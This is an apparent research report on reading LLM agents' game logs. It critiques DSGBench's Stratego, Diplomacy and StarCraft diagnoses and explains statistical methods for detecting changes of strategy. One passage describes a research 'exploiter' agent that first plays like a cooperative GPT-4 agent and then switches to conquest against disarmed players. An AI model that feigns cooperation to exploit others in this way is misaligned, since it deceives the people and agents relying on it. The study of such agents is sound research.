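Tang and colleagues give a late-game example in three steps. In the first two, a Miner moves to row 4, column 5, and then to row 3, column 5. The third, "Proceed without considering potential bomb placements", is the analyst's conclusion rather than a move, but it's listed as if it were part of the evidence. They say the agent overlooked bombs and should have adjusted the Miner's path.

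Their table, however, quotes the agent's reasoning for the move to row 3. The agent expected the Miner to open a path and to be "in a position to defuse any bombs that might be encountered". So it did consider bombs, which aren't a danger to a Miner. The position also makes the move look sensible, since the agent had 20 pieces left and the opponent had 9. In the sample boards, each side starts with six bombs and a flag, none of which can move. Up to seven of the opponent's nine pieces could therefore have been immobile, and a Miner is the right piece to send against bombs.

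A fairer criticism is that a stronger hidden piece could have captured the Miner, a risk the agent doesn't mention in the quoted reasoning.

Another Stratego example, meant to show a failure to adapt, describes the agent advancing its Marshal, the strongest piece, without reassessing new threats. In that round the opponent went from 26 pieces to 24, and the agent lost none. This doesn't prove that the move was wise, but it makes the round an odd example to choose.

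The agents may well have handled hidden information badly in other rounds. If so, the prompt could be part of the reason. In Stratego, a piece that has moved can't be a bomb or the flag, so it helps to remember which enemy pieces have moved. The sample prompt's history has only five moves, all the agent's own, so the agent has only the current board from which to work out which enemy pieces have moved.

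The instructions about ranks are also confusing. According to them, every enemy rank is concealed during the model's turn and can be inferred only from the history, but the sample board marks one enemy piece as a bomb. Before blaming an agent for ignoring an old clue, an analyst should check whether its prompt still contained the clue and whether the instructions correctly described where to find it.

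### Diplomacy: why did Turkey keep disbanding its army?

The Diplomacy example needs more background, because DSGBench uses a variant with an unusual goal. Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare Diplomacy*, designed it to measure cooperation. As in the ordinary game, seven powers compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and these centres support armies and fleets. In ordinary Diplomacy, the first player to hold 18 centres wins. In the variant, each player receives Welfare Points every winter:

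$$\text{points gained} = \text{supply centres} - \text{units}$$

The game stops after a fixed number of years, and each player tries to collect as many points as possible. Nobody wins in the usual sense. DSGBench explains this goal in its prompt, along with the trade-off that an undefended country earns more but may lose centres to an invader.

In the trace, an agent playing Turkey makes a non-aggression pact with Austria. It disbands an army in the winter of 1901 and another in the winter of 1902, each time to gain points. Tang and colleagues say it kept disbanding units in later years while the other powers were building theirs. They interpret this as a failure to adapt, "possibly due to memory limits".

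The first two disbandments follow from the rules. Turkey loses one point a year for each unit it keeps, and would lose the same for each centre taken from it. Keeping a unit is therefore worthwhile only if it saves at least one centre on average. With a pact in place and no reported attack, giving up some units was a reasonable bet.

Mukobi and colleagues even use mass disarmament as their upper benchmark, with a hard-coded policy in which every power peacefully takes its share of the neutral centres in the first year, then disbands all its units. Turkey would then hold five centres and earn five points a year, reaching 25 by the winter of 1905, compared with 6 in the trace. Turkey's bigger problem may have been that it hadn't taken enough neutral centres when they were available. It held only three centres in 1902, which we can confirm from its own reasoning, but the analysis doesn't mention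 this problem. The benchmark works only because all seven powers disarm together, however, so we can't use it to judge whether Turkey was right to stay weak once others had started arming.

It's also unclear whether Turkey stayed weak. The table gives Turkey's orders up to the winter of 1902, and only short summaries and point totals after that. Tang and colleagues infer further disbandments from the rising totals. This inference doesn't work, because a player with more centres than units gains points every winter even if it changes nothing.

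| Winter | Turkey's total | Gain | Centres minus units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1901 | 0 → 1 | 1 | 3 − 2 |
| 1902 | 1 → 3 | 2 | 3 − 1 |
| 1903 | 3 → 4 | 1 | Must equal 1; centres and units not given |
| 1904–1905 | 4 → 6 | 2 | Not given |

Turkey would have gained 2 points again in 1903 if it had done nothing, and 3 if it had disbanded its last unit. It gained only 1, so unless the totals are wrong, the gap between its centres and units had shrunk, probably because it had built a unit or lost a centre. Tang and colleagues instead took the same figures as a sign that it had disbanded another unit.

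The rise from 4 to 6 is harder to interpret. It is dated autumn 1905 in the table but winter in the text. If it covers the winters of 1904 and 1905, Turkey gained one point in each, and nothing need have changed. If it all came from the winter of 1904, Turkey either disbanded a unit or gained a centre. But the summary for that winter has "All powers" building units. If "all" includes Turkey, the agent did build units, contrary to the criticism in the analysis.

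Memory is a doubtful explanation in any case. The prompt includes model-written summaries of past messages, and orders from only the last three phases. By the winter of 1905, after spring, autumn and retreat phases, it no longer included the previous winter's orders. But it also lists how many units and centres every power currently has, so Turkey could see its neighbours' armies without remembering when they were built. If it ignored them, it more likely misjudged the danger or decided that the points were worth the risk.

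Tang and colleagues often hedge in their detailed analysis. They write that Turkey "likely" disbanded in 1903, call the early pattern a "possible problem", and offer reliance on previously successful approaches as an alternative explanation to memory limits. They also note that nobody openly broke a promise early in the trace. They leave most of these hedges out of the main text, where they write that agents "often fail to maintain a consistent memory of key events".

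The experiments by Mukobi and colleagues give much better evidence of a similar failure, because their log records an attacker taking centres, whereas in Turkey's case we don't know that anyone attacked. They built an "exploiter" that at first played like an ordinary GPT-4 agent. Once the other players had ten or fewer units between them, or three years had passed, it switched to a policy trained for conquest. It went back to disarming and collecting points when it had taken more than ten centres or the game had two years left. Even a single exploiter profited at the others' expense. The language-model agents kept disbanding units beside openly aggressive neighbours, and still attributed peaceful motives to them long after the attacks had begun. The models were from 2023, and the researchers ran only one game for each choice of exploiters, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

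DSGBench's appendix also has a counterexample. In another Diplomacy game, an agent playing Germany writes that after Russian aggression its plan for complete demilitarization is "no longer feasible", and it turns to rebuilding. If the case study had used this trace, readers might have concluded that the agents adapt well.

### Can another language model read the log?

One way to reduce a long log is to ask another language model what happened in it. DSGBench's StarCraft agents do something similar. Their prompt contains observations from several rounds and instructions to report an overview, the stage of the game, the state of the economy and technology, both sides' strategies and the key information.

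The results aren't always good. In one sample observation, from ten minutes into a game, the agent has 5,390 unspent minerals, one base and 15 workers, only three more than at the start. The model still describes the economy as strong because the reserves are high, although DSGBench's own EER metric penalizes unspent minerals.

Summaries can also get simple events wrong. In a sample Diplomacy prompt, the model's summary of the winter of 1902 lists Germany disbanding its fleet in Kiel twice, but the order history in the same prompt records it once. The likely cause is that agents write draft orders in every round of messages, while the game carries out only the last set. Treating drafts as orders will produce too many events. It could also produce the wrong unit, since Turkey first planned to disband a fleet that winter but ended up disbanding an army.

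*Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a more systematic test of models as readers. The researchers generated games of Rock-Paper-Scissors between programs whose rules they knew, then asked language models to identify the rules from the moves. Some programs ignored past moves and either always played the same move or drew their moves from one of 16 fixed distributions. Others, the "Markov" players, followed a fixed rule based on recent moves, such as the opponent's last one.

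Very different rules can produce the same move totals. Suppose one player copies the opponent's previous move and another picks at random. If the opponent plays each of three moves a third of the time, both players will too, and we can tell them apart only by the order of their moves.

The researchers tested seven model configurations, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and two versions of DeepSeek. The logs had 100, 200, 500 or 1,000 rounds, with 150 pairs of players at each length. A hundred of these pairs included a Markov player. All seven configurations were less accurate on average on the Markov players, and the gap was statistically significant for all but GPT-5.

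When the logs grew from 100 rounds to 1,000, all seven became less accurate on players who ignored the past, and nearly all became less accurate on Markov players. The logs did contain enough information, because a simple maximum-likelihood program, which picks the candidate rule that makes the observed moves most probable, scored 100% at every length. A program that counts matches can almost always tell a copying player from a random one, because over 100 rounds a player choosing evenly at random would match the copying rule in all 99 testable rounds with a probability of $(1/3)^{99}$, or about one in $10^{47}$.

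In a further experiment, the models had to identify the strategies and then continue the game. Wang and colleagues examined 282 cases where a model had identified the strategy wrongly. In 41.8% of them, the overall mix of moves was still within 0.02 of the true mix in total variation distance, which means that the two probabilities for any set of moves differed by at most two percentage points. Someone who checked the model's account against the totals alone would have accepted many of these errors.

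Even a model that names the right strategy may not be able to apply it. The researchers gave four configurations the true history and asked only for the next move:

| Configuration | Next move correct, when it had identified the player | Next move correct, all cases |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 97.2% | 93.3% |
| GPT-5 | 89.5% | 82.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 70.0% | 54.2% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 66.7% | 52.5% |

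DeepSeek Chat and DeepSeek Reasoner are two settings of the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so the choice of setting can matter a lot to someone reading the log.

These experiments suggest that a program should do the counting in a log of moves. It can test candidate rules over the whole game, and the language model can then read the text around a few selected decisions. But the experiments used only lists of moves from a very small game, with players whose rules never changed. They didn't test how well a model can find the step that changed the course of a complicated game, or whether it can make good use of an agent's written reasoning.

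Researchers can test how well a reader finds changes of strategy by planting known changes in their own logs. They could script a player to switch from tit-for-tat to constant defection in a chosen round, hide the script from the reader, and count how often the reader identifies that round. Some logs should contain no switch, to test whether the reader reports switches that didn't happen.

The question "Where did the agent's strategy fail?" presupposes a failure. It's safer to ask whether anything changed, which log lines support the answer and which count against it. The reader, whether a model or a person, needs the rules of the game, the goal from the agent's prompt and numbered log lines. The reader also needs to know who wrote each field, or could easily mistake the agent's "Suggestions" for an analyst's verdict.

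### A procedure for selecting and reading decisions

The analyst should set the sampling rule before reading any of the reasoning. A program can pick part of the sample by looking for triggers such as a sharp fall in a metric, the first use of a new type of action, or any retry or fallback. The rest should be random, to catch what the triggers miss. If a mistake occurs in 5% of decisions, a random sample of 59 has about a 95% chance of including at least one case. Hand-picked examples, such as five chosen rounds of Stratego, can't support a claim about what agents "frequently" do.

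The sample should also include games that the agent won. If an agent loses after an opening without defences, but opens the same way in most of its wins, the opening is less likely to be the cause of the loss. Tang and colleagues ran ten matches per scenario, so they could have counted how often that opening preceded a successful early attack.

Next, two readers should review the same decisions separately. The second shouldn't know the first reader's diagnosis, the name of the model or the result of the game. Each reader should judge a decision using only what the agent had received by then, and only afterwards look at later rounds. Otherwise, a reasonable risk that turned out badly is likely to look like a blunder. A language model can serve as one of the readers if it has done well on planted cases.

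The readers' raw agreement can be misleading when important decisions are rare. Suppose that each reader marks 10 out of 100 decisions as turning points, and that they have 6 in common. They agree on those 6 and on the 86 that neither marked, which makes 92%. But two readers who each marked 10 at random would agree on 82% on average. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

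$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.92 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.56$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means the readers agree no more than expected by chance, and 1 means they agree completely. By this measure, the two readers agree only moderately. If they often mark neighbouring rounds for the same event, they can decide beforehand to count marks within, for example, two rounds of each other as a match. They then have to recalculate the chance agreement under that looser rule. Even readers who agree closely might both be wrong, for example by mistaking the "Strategy" field for a plan.

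Finally, a diagnosis should cite the log lines behind every factual statement and keep interpretation separate from the facts. For Turkey, "disbanded an army in the winter of 1902" can cite the order "A CON D" (D means disband). "Disbanded more units by 1905" would need a similar line, but the table has none. "Ignored a threat" would need the positions of hostile units near Turkey's centres, and "forgot about the threat" would also need a prompt that lacked that information. An analyst who had to cite these lines would have noticed that the later disbandments were guesses. The analyst would also have noticed the error in the StarCraft diagnosis, which says the agent failed to expand, because the log shows the agent ordering an expansion.

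## Detecting a change of strategy from actions

An agent that cooperates for most of a game and then starts to defect may have adopted a new rule. It may also have kept its old rule and reached a situation where that rule requires defection. Or its moves may always have been partly random, and it happened to defect more often in this stretch of the game. A list of moves can look the same in all three cases.

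A player that follows the same rule throughout can easily seem to change strategy when its circumstances change. In *Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024), three models played 100-round Prisoner's Dilemmas against opponents that cooperated at random with a fixed probability. Llama 3 cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds with every opponent that sometimes defected, and in nearly all rounds with the one that never did. GRIM, which cooperates until the opponent first defects and then always defects, would produce a similar gap, so the gap doesn't show that Llama 3 had a separate strategy for opponents that never defected. An opponent that cooperates 90% of the time first defects in round ten on average, so a GRIM player would cooperate with it in only about 10 rounds out of 100.

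Random variation needs a different treatment. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, separate it from change with a short formula. Let $p_t$ be the probability that the agent cooperates in round $t$. If we draw one action using round $t$'s probability and another, independently, using round $t+1$'s, the chance that the two actions differ is

$$E_t = (p_{t+1}-p_t)^2 + p_t(1-p_t) + p_{t+1}(1-p_{t+1})$$

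The first term measures how much the probability changed, and the other two measure how random the agent was in each round. If an agent cooperates half the time in both rounds, $E_t$ is 0.5, all of it from randomness. If its probability of cooperating falls from 90% to 10%, $E_t$ is 0.82, of which 0.64 comes from the change in probability.

A log of one game doesn't contain these probabilities. Lorè and colleagues read them from models with open weights. With a commercial model, a researcher can estimate them by sending the same prompt many times. Even then, the researcher can't tell from the first term whether a player has adopted a new rule or is still following its old one. For example, a tit-for-tat player's probability of cooperating drops from near 1 to near 0 when its opponent defects, although its rule hasn't changed.

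Actions alone can sometimes rule out randomness. An agent that cooperates with a steady probability $p$ and ignores the past will switch actions in $2p(1-p)$ of rounds on average, which is never more than half. Lorè and colleagues found that Qwen 2.5 7B switched in 94.4% of rounds when players couldn't exchange messages, so they could exclude this kind of randomness. A fixed rule such as "do the opposite of last time" would also produce frequent switching, so the agent need not have changed its strategy every round.

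### Action rates after each outcome

The simplest method is to count what the agent does after each outcome of the previous round:

$$\hat p_{xy} = \frac{\text{times the agent cooperated after outcome } xy}{\text{times outcome } xy \text{ occurred}}$$

If an agent reacts differently to the same outcome in early and late rounds, that is evidence of a new rule. For example, an agent that cooperated after CC (both players cooperated) in 18 of 20 early cases but 6 of 20 late ones has probably changed its rule.

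Here is an invented game of twelve rounds with a single defection by the opponent:

| Round | 1–6 | 7 | 8–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | C | C | D |
| Opponent | C | D | C |

The agent cooperated in all 6 rounds that followed CC. It defected in the one round after CD and in all 4 rounds after DC. We can't tell from these counts whether its reaction to any outcome changed, because CC occurred only before the agent started defecting and DC only afterward. DD never occurred. Four rounds after DC are also very few, since an agent that cooperated half the time after DC would still defect in all four with a probability of about 6%.

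Conditional rates are still much better than an average by round. Huynh and colleagues plot the average choice of Mistral Large over ten rounds and find a jump in defection in round two. They suggest that the model was either retaliating for a defection in round one or probing its opponent. Splitting the round-two moves by what the opponent did in round one would help to tell which. If the model was retaliating, the extra defections should come mostly in games where the opponent had just defected, a pattern we would not expect from probing.

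The method assumes that only the previous round matters, so it can badly mislabel an agent with a longer memory. One of the five traits that Fontana and colleagues measure is "troublemaking", the rate of defection right after the opponent has cooperated. In the twelve-round game, the agent's four defections in rounds nine to twelve would all count as troublemaking. If the agent plays GRIM, however, it is defecting in those rounds to punish the opponent's defection in round seven.

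### Scoring a fixed rule against a switch

To use the whole history, we can compute how probable the agent's moves would be under each candidate rule. Assume that a player following rule $k$ makes the prescribed move with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and slips with probability $\varepsilon$, independently in each round. If $m_k$ of its $n$ moves differ from what the rule prescribes, the likelihood of the record is

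$$L_k = (1-\varepsilon)^{\,n-m_k}\,\varepsilon^{\,m_k}$$

The program works out each prescription from the history as it really happened, including any slips. With $\varepsilon = 5\%$, the twelve-round game gives:

| Explanation | Rounds it gets wrong | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| GRIM | None | 0.54 |
| WSLS | None | 0.54 |
| TFT | 9–12 | 0.000004 |
| ALLC | 8–12 | 0.0000002 |
| ALLD | 1–7 | 0.0000000006 |
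| ALLC, then ALLD from an unknown round | Depends on the round | 0.055 |

TFT does badly because it would have forgiven the opponent in round nine. GRIM and WSLS both prescribe every move the agent made.

The last row needs more explanation. A switch from ALLC to ALLD in exactly round eight also fits every move, so its likelihood is 0.54 too. But an analyst who chooses round eight after looking at the moves is giving the switch an unfair advantage. Before the game, the first round of ALLD could have been any from two to twelve. We therefore average over all eleven possibilities:

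$$\frac{1}{11}\sum_{s=2}^{12} L_s \approx 0.055$$

Here $s$ is the first round of ALLD. Most of the eleven possible values of $s$ contribute almost nothing, because the likelihood falls by a factor of 19 for each round of error in $s$.

The record is about ten times as probable under GRIM as under a switch at an unknown time. If we gave GRIM, WSLS and the switch equal chances beforehand, the switch would end up with about 5%. The assumed error rate has little effect on this result. With slips in 20% of rounds, GRIM's advantage falls from about 10 to 1 to about 6.6 to 1. The starting chances matter more. If the log records a new model version or prompt template in round eight, the analyst has a reason independent of the moves to expect a change there, and no longer has to spread the switch's probability over all the rounds in which it could have happened.

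A fixed rule therefore explains the apparent shift better than a change of strategy does, but we still don't know which rule the agent followed. Unless the agent slips, GRIM and WSLS will give the same moves until the opponent defects again. If the opponent defected in round thirteen, while the agent was defecting too, WSLS would return to cooperation in round fourteen and GRIM would keep defecting. The agent's move in round fourteen would then favour one rule over the other by 19 to 1.

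Continuing this game would not distinguish GRIM from a switch to ALLD in round eight, because both prescribe the same moves from then on. Telling them apart requires new games in which the opponent first defects in other rounds. If the agent's defection follows the opponent's each time, a series of coincidental switches is very unlikely.

In the DeepSeek game at the start of this report, the model cooperated seven times and then defected twenty-three times against an opponent that always cooperated. WSLS with a single slip in round eight has a likelihood of $0.95^{29} \times 0.05 \approx 0.011$, and a switch from ALLC to ALLD at an unknown round has a likelihood of about 0.008. These are so close that the moves give almost no reason to prefer either explanation. The 5% error rate is only an assumption, and the switch would be more plausible if the model almost never slipped.

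How a program codes a rule can matter as much as which rules it includes. In the opening game, if the program decides GRIM's move from the last round only, as in the table of standard strategies, the agent's own slip sets off permanent defection and GRIM ties with WSLS. If GRIM instead defects only after the *opponent* has defected, it prescribes cooperation throughout and gets twenty-three moves wrong.

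### Estimating the mix of strategies in many games

Economists usually pool many games. The strategy frequency estimation method, which Dal Bó and Fréchette introduced in 2011 for experiments with people, estimates what share of the players follows each candidate rule. It does this by choosing the shares $\varphi_k$, which add up to 1, and the error rate $\varepsilon$ that maximise

$$\ell(\varphi,\varepsilon) = \sum_i \ln \sum_k \varphi_k\,(1-\varepsilon)^{\,n_i-m_{ik}}\,\varepsilon^{\,m_{ik}}$$

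where player $i$ made $n_i$ moves, of which $m_{ik}$ differ from rule $k$. The inner sum is the likelihood from the previous section, averaged over rules according to their shares.

One common way to find the maximum is to start with a guess at the shares. The program uses these shares to compute the probability that each player follows each rule, which is $\varphi_k L_{ik}$ divided by its sum over all rules. It then averages these probabilities over the players to get new shares, updates the error rate to match, and repeats until the values barely change.

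More games don't help if they are all ambiguous in the same way. If every record looked like the twelve-round game, any split between GRIM and WSLS would fit equally well, and a program estimating the split would return the shares it started with, whether 50 to 50 or 80 to 20.

The usual version also assumes that each player keeps one rule throughout, so it can't detect a change of strategy. To find one, an analyst has to fit the early and late rounds separately or add candidate rules that include a switch. The program still needs the early history when it fits the late rounds. Without it, a GRIM player who is already punishing someone will look like a player who defects for no reason.

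Fontana and colleagues used this method to profile Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5, all since superseded. They ran 100 games for each model and type of opponent. GRIM best described all three models against hostile opponents. When the opponent cooperated more than about 60% of the time, ALLC became the best description of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, while GRIM remained the best description of Llama 3. This is a difference between games with different opponents, so although Fontana and colleagues call it a shift in strategy, no agent need have changed its rule during a game. A single lenient rule, such as "defect only if the opponent has defected in at least four of the last ten rounds", could look like GRIM against a hostile opponent and like ALLC against a friendly one.

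Fontana and colleagues write that the scores for candidate strategies in these profiles needn't add up to 1, so we can't read them as shares of players. Their prompts also listed only the last ten rounds and the players' total points, so an agent following GRIM would have had to infer older defections from the totals. "GRIM" here describes the moves, and the model may have produced them by a quite different rule.

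A more recent study has the opposite problem, with too few defections to learn from. In *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026), 234 people played either GPT-5.2 or another person. After each round the game had an 80% chance of continuing, so games lasted five rounds on average. In the treatments where players could chat before every round, the method assigned unconditional cooperation to 40% of those facing the AI and 15% of those facing a person. It assigned TFT to none of those facing the AI and 40% of those facing a person.

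This could mean that people are more wary of each other than of GPT-5.2, but the estimated shares depend on the few games in which someone defected. People cooperated with the AI in about 85% of rounds when they could chat, and ALLC, TFT, GRIM and WSLS all produce the same moves in a game where nobody defects. Anwar and Georgalos warn that their estimates don't clearly separate unconditional cooperators from conditional ones.

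TFT fitted GPT-5.2's own play best in every treatment, and GRIM had a sizeable share only when the players chatted once, before the first round. But GPT-5.2 punished defections for longer than people did. A pure TFT player stops punishing as soon as its partner cooperates again, so TFT may not fully describe the model's behaviour.

### Classifiers trained on synthetic play

Researchers can train a classifier instead of writing down a likelihood. They have programs with known strategies play many games, train the classifier to recognise the strategy from the moves, and then give it games played by LLM agents. Huynh and colleagues did this in December 2025 with the strategies ALLC, ALLD, TFT and WSLS. The programs played without error in half of the synthetic conditions and made a random move 5% of the time in the other half. The classifier received the outcome and the player's action from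 each round, in order.

Simple classifiers such as logistic regression scored above 90% on games without errors, but they did worse when the programs made errors. A long short-term memory network, which reads a sequence one step at a time and carries information forward, still reached about 94%, so the researchers chose it for the LLM games. That figure applies only to programs that follow one of the four rules, and nobody can compute the network's accuracy on LLM agents because the right answers are unknown.

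The classifier gives each agent four probabilities that add up to 1. Huynh and colleagues kept a game only if the top strategy's probability exceeded 0.9 for both players. They set the other games aside for separate analysis because the agents in them might be moving from one strategy to another, mixing strategies or playing inconsistently. The filter is a sensible precaution against overconfident labels, but it would tend to remove agents that changed strategy halfway through a game.

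The cut-off may also drop cooperative games more often than hostile ones. An ideal classifier would use the likelihoods above with a 5% error rate and start with equal probabilities for the four strategies. After ten rounds of mutual cooperation, ALLC, TFT and WSLS all fit perfectly, so each has a probability of about a third and the game falls below the cut-off. After ten rounds of mutual defection, ALLD fits perfectly and TFT fits all but the first round, so ALLD has a probability of about 95% and the game is kept. A real network may behave differently, but researchers should check the share of games it drops separately for cooperative and hostile play.

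Huynh and colleagues recognised that one game can fit several strategies. They therefore added simple rules that attach every compatible label, and their charts split these combined labels into single strategies. The resulting percentages seem to count labels rather than games:

| Model | Percentages given in the text |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | ALLC 31.7, WSLS 29.6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | WSLS 46.5 |
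| Mistral Large | TFT 29.9, ALLC 26.1, WSLS 24.3, ALLD 19.7 |
| GPT-4o | WSLS 34.1, ALLC 26.4, ALLD 10.2 |

If so, one game of steady cooperation could raise the figures for ALLC, TFT and WSLS together. It would then be unclear whether Claude's first two figures describe two kinds of behaviour or count many of the same games.

The paper also contradicts itself about Llama. In the results, WSLS is Llama's most common strategy, with a larger share than any strategy has in any other model, but according to the conclusion, Llama "frequently defaults to an always-defect pattern". The findings about language are also inconsistent. In the main text, Arabic and Vietnamese prompts led to the most constant defection, but in an appendix that appears to use the classifier's labels alone, English prompts led to the most defection and Vietnamese prompts to the most unconditional cooperation. If the difference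 does come from the labelling method, conclusions about how language affects strategy depend on a choice unrelated to the agents.

The results section suggests that Option A in this study meant defection rather than cooperation, a question left open earlier, because it describes the payoffs as penalties that the agents should minimise. However, the methods section ranks the same numbers as rewards.

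A more basic problem is that any such classifier compares only the strategies on its list. Suppose an agent departs from ALLC in three rounds out of ten and from each of the other three rules in at least five. An ideal classifier would call it ALLC with more than 99% confidence, even though a real ALLC player with a 5% error rate would depart from the rule three or more times in ten rounds only about 1% of the time. Analysts should therefore report how well the best-fitting rule matches the agent's actions, as well as how much better it fits than the others.

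A classifier must divide its 100% among the strategies it knows, even when an agent follows none of them. This is a problem for the agents that switched actions every round. Lorè and colleagues found that they often switched in step with their partners, so that mutual cooperation alternated with mutual defection. None of the five standard rules prescribes this. In ten such rounds starting with cooperation, ALLC, ALLD and WSLS each correctly predict exactly five of the agent's actions, no better than a coin toss. The missing rule is to switch after every round, whatever the result. Anwar and Georgalos cite work by Kasberger and colleagues in which learning algorithms sustained cooperation partly through this strategy, called win-shift-lose-shift. People hardly ever use it, so a list based on human play would leave it out.

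### Change-point tests

A change-point test searches for a round at which the behaviour changed. The program splits the game after each possible round $\tau$, fits the two parts separately, and compares the best split with a fit to the whole game:

$$G = \max_{1 \le \tau < n}\left[\ln \hat L_{1:\tau} + \ln \hat L_{\tau+1:n}\right] - \ln \hat L_{1:n}$$

Here $\hat L$ is the highest likelihood the chosen model can reach on those rounds. Two separate fits are always at least as good as one, and the program picks the best of many splits, so $G$ will usually be above zero even for a player whose strategy never changes. To judge whether an observed $G$ is large enough to suggest a change, the analyst can simulate many games between an unchanging player and the same opponent and count how often $G$ is at least as high.

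The choice of model determines what kind of change the test can find. The most obvious model assumes a constant probability of cooperation before the split and another after it. Our twelve-round game has seven cooperations followed by five defections. These actions could occur in 792 different orders, only two of which separate them perfectly into two blocks. If every order were equally likely, such a separation would occur about 0.25% of the time, so the test would find a highly significant change. The *rate* of cooperation did change, but GRIM produces this change without altering its rule. If we instead test for a change in how often the agent departs from GRIM, $G$ is zero for every split because the agent never departs from it.

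Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, ran a simpler test for drift in auctions. They had GPT-4o play fifteen rounds and included the results of earlier rounds in each prompt, with an instruction to learn from them. The bidders drew new private values for the item every round. In one version the highest bidder paid its own bid, and in the other it paid the second-highest bid. The measure of error was the average distance between the bid $b$ and the theoretically best bid $b^*$, scaled by the average best bid:

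$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,|b-b^*|}{\mathbb{E}[b^*]}$$

In the first-price auction, $b^*$ is somewhat below the bidder's value, and in the second-price auction it equals the value. Because the measure is relative to the value drawn in that round, a higher bid for a more valuable item doesn't count as a change.

| Auction | First five rounds | Last five rounds | p-value (t-test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price | 0.2523 | 0.2524 | 0.997 |
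| Second-price | 0.1282 | 0.1447 | 0.334 |

A test for a straight-line trend and another for any steady rise or fall also found no trend. Shah and colleagues conclude that the size of the bidding errors was remarkably stable.

That seems fair for first-price auctions, at least on average. In second-price auctions the errors grew by 13%, and their rank correlation with the round number was about 0.40. With fifteen rounds, the correlation would have had to reach about 0.51 to be significant at the 5% level, so the test could have missed a moderate drift. The measure also doesn't distinguish bids that are too high from bids that are too low, so a bidder that went from bidding 20% too much to bidding 20% too little would show no change. Neither would a group in which some bidders improved while others got worse. Comparing the first and last five rounds can also miss an agent that changed strategy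 in the middle and then changed back.

Fontana and colleagues found a large change in play within a game. Against an opponent that always defected, Llama 2 learned to defect within five to ten rounds. It kept defecting when the prompt contained only the last ten rounds, but when the prompt contained the full history, it drifted back and cooperated completely after round fifty. None of the five standard rules would learn to defect and later settle into steady cooperation with such an opponent, so an analyst using those rules should report a change of strategy. The opponent never changed, so the growing history is the likely cause.

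However, the published curve averages 100 games, so its gradual rise could mean either that every agent slowly became more cooperative or that the agents changed abruptly in different rounds. A change-point test on each game separately could distinguish between these explanations.

### Hidden Markov models of switching

A change-point test usually looks for a single lasting change. A hidden Markov model allows the agent to switch back and forth between a fixed number of hidden states, each with its own rule. Two sets of numbers define it: the probability $A_{ij}$ of moving from state $i$ to state $j$ between rounds, and the probability of each action $a_t$ in a state, given the history $h_t$. The program goes through the game once, updating

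$$\alpha_t(j) = P(a_t \mid h_t, j)\sum_i \alpha_{t-1}(i)\,A_{ij}$$

where $\alpha_t(j)$ is the joint probability of all actions up to round $t$ and of being in state $j$ at that point. For the first round, a starting probability for each state replaces the sum. Adding up the final values gives the likelihood of the whole game. A second pass, from the last round to the first, gives the probability of each state in each round.

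The standard version assumes that the chance of a switch depends only on the current state. An agent with a 90% chance of staying in its state each round will stay there for ten rounds on average, whatever its opponent does.

We applied the model to the twelve-round game with ALLC and ALLD as the two states, equal starting chances, a 90% chance of staying in the same state and a 5% chance of a slip. Its likelihood is about 0.011, roughly one fiftieth of GRIM's, but an analyst who fitted only this model would not find that out. They would see an 88% probability that the agent was in the ALLC state for seven rounds and then the ALLD state for five. The model assigns such a high probability to one switching time because we allowed no explanation without a switch. A fairer analysis would include GRIM or WSLS among the states and compare the result with a model that has only one state.

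*Joint modeling for learning decision-making dynamics in behavioral experiments* (Bian, Guo and Wang, 2025) applied a hidden Markov model to people, including patients with major depression. The participants identified faces in two blocks of 100 trials, and one correct answer earned rewards more often than the other. People learn from rewards in the model's "engaged" state and guess at random in its "lapsed" state.

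The engaged state is a further example of changing actions under an unchanged rule. After each reward $R$, the person's estimate $Q$ of an action's value moves towards it by a fixed fraction $\beta$:

$$Q_{\text{new}} = Q_{\text{old}} + \beta\,(R - Q_{\text{old}})$$

The person chooses the action with the higher estimate more often as the difference between the estimates grows. Choices can therefore change a great deal over 200 trials while the learning rule stays the same. An analyst who fits a model with two constant choice rates might well infer a switch of strategy.

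Bian and colleagues warn that actions alone often contain too little information to estimate such models reliably. They add response times, since a very quick answer may indicate a lapse. They also check the states against measurements not used to define them, and find that brain activity was associated with decisions in the engaged state but not in the lapsed one.

This approach doesn't transfer directly to LLM agents, because their response time depends on server load and output length. The number of reasoning tokens might serve instead, but a long response isn't necessarily a careful one. The warning about actions probably applies even more strongly to LLM agents, because their games typically have ten or twenty rounds rather than 200. Huynh and colleagues plan to extend their games to more than 100 rounds and try hidden Markov models on them. They also cite research on people in which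 games of fewer than 25 rounds mostly captured players who were still learning.

### Known final rounds and repeated searches

An agent that knows which round is the last has a reason to change its behaviour near the end, because a defection in the final round can't provoke retaliation. "Cooperate until round nine, then defect" is a fixed rule, but the five standard strategies don't use the round number, so an analysis limited to them would wrongly detect a change of strategy.

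Huynh and colleagues also had three agents play a public goods game, in which each player could pay 10 into a pot that the software multiplied and divided equally. The agents knew there would be ten rounds, and by the end they had mostly stopped contributing. They may have been reacting to the approaching end, but contributions had been falling since the early rounds, so disappointment with the other players may also have played a part. Running games of different announced lengths would help distinguish these explanations. If the drop comes in round eight of ten and round eighteen of twenty, the agents are probably responding to the end. Lorè and colleagues avoided the problem by not telling their agents that the games lasted ten rounds.

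A rule that counts rounds from the start is harder to tell from a real switch. If we don't know in advance how many rounds of cooperation the rule prescribes, we have to average its likelihood over the possible numbers. This gives the same result as for a switch from ALLC to ALLD at an unknown round, so a single game can't distinguish the two. If the game is played several times under identical conditions, a counting rule should produce the change in the same round each time, apart from slips, whereas spontaneous switches should occur in different rounds.

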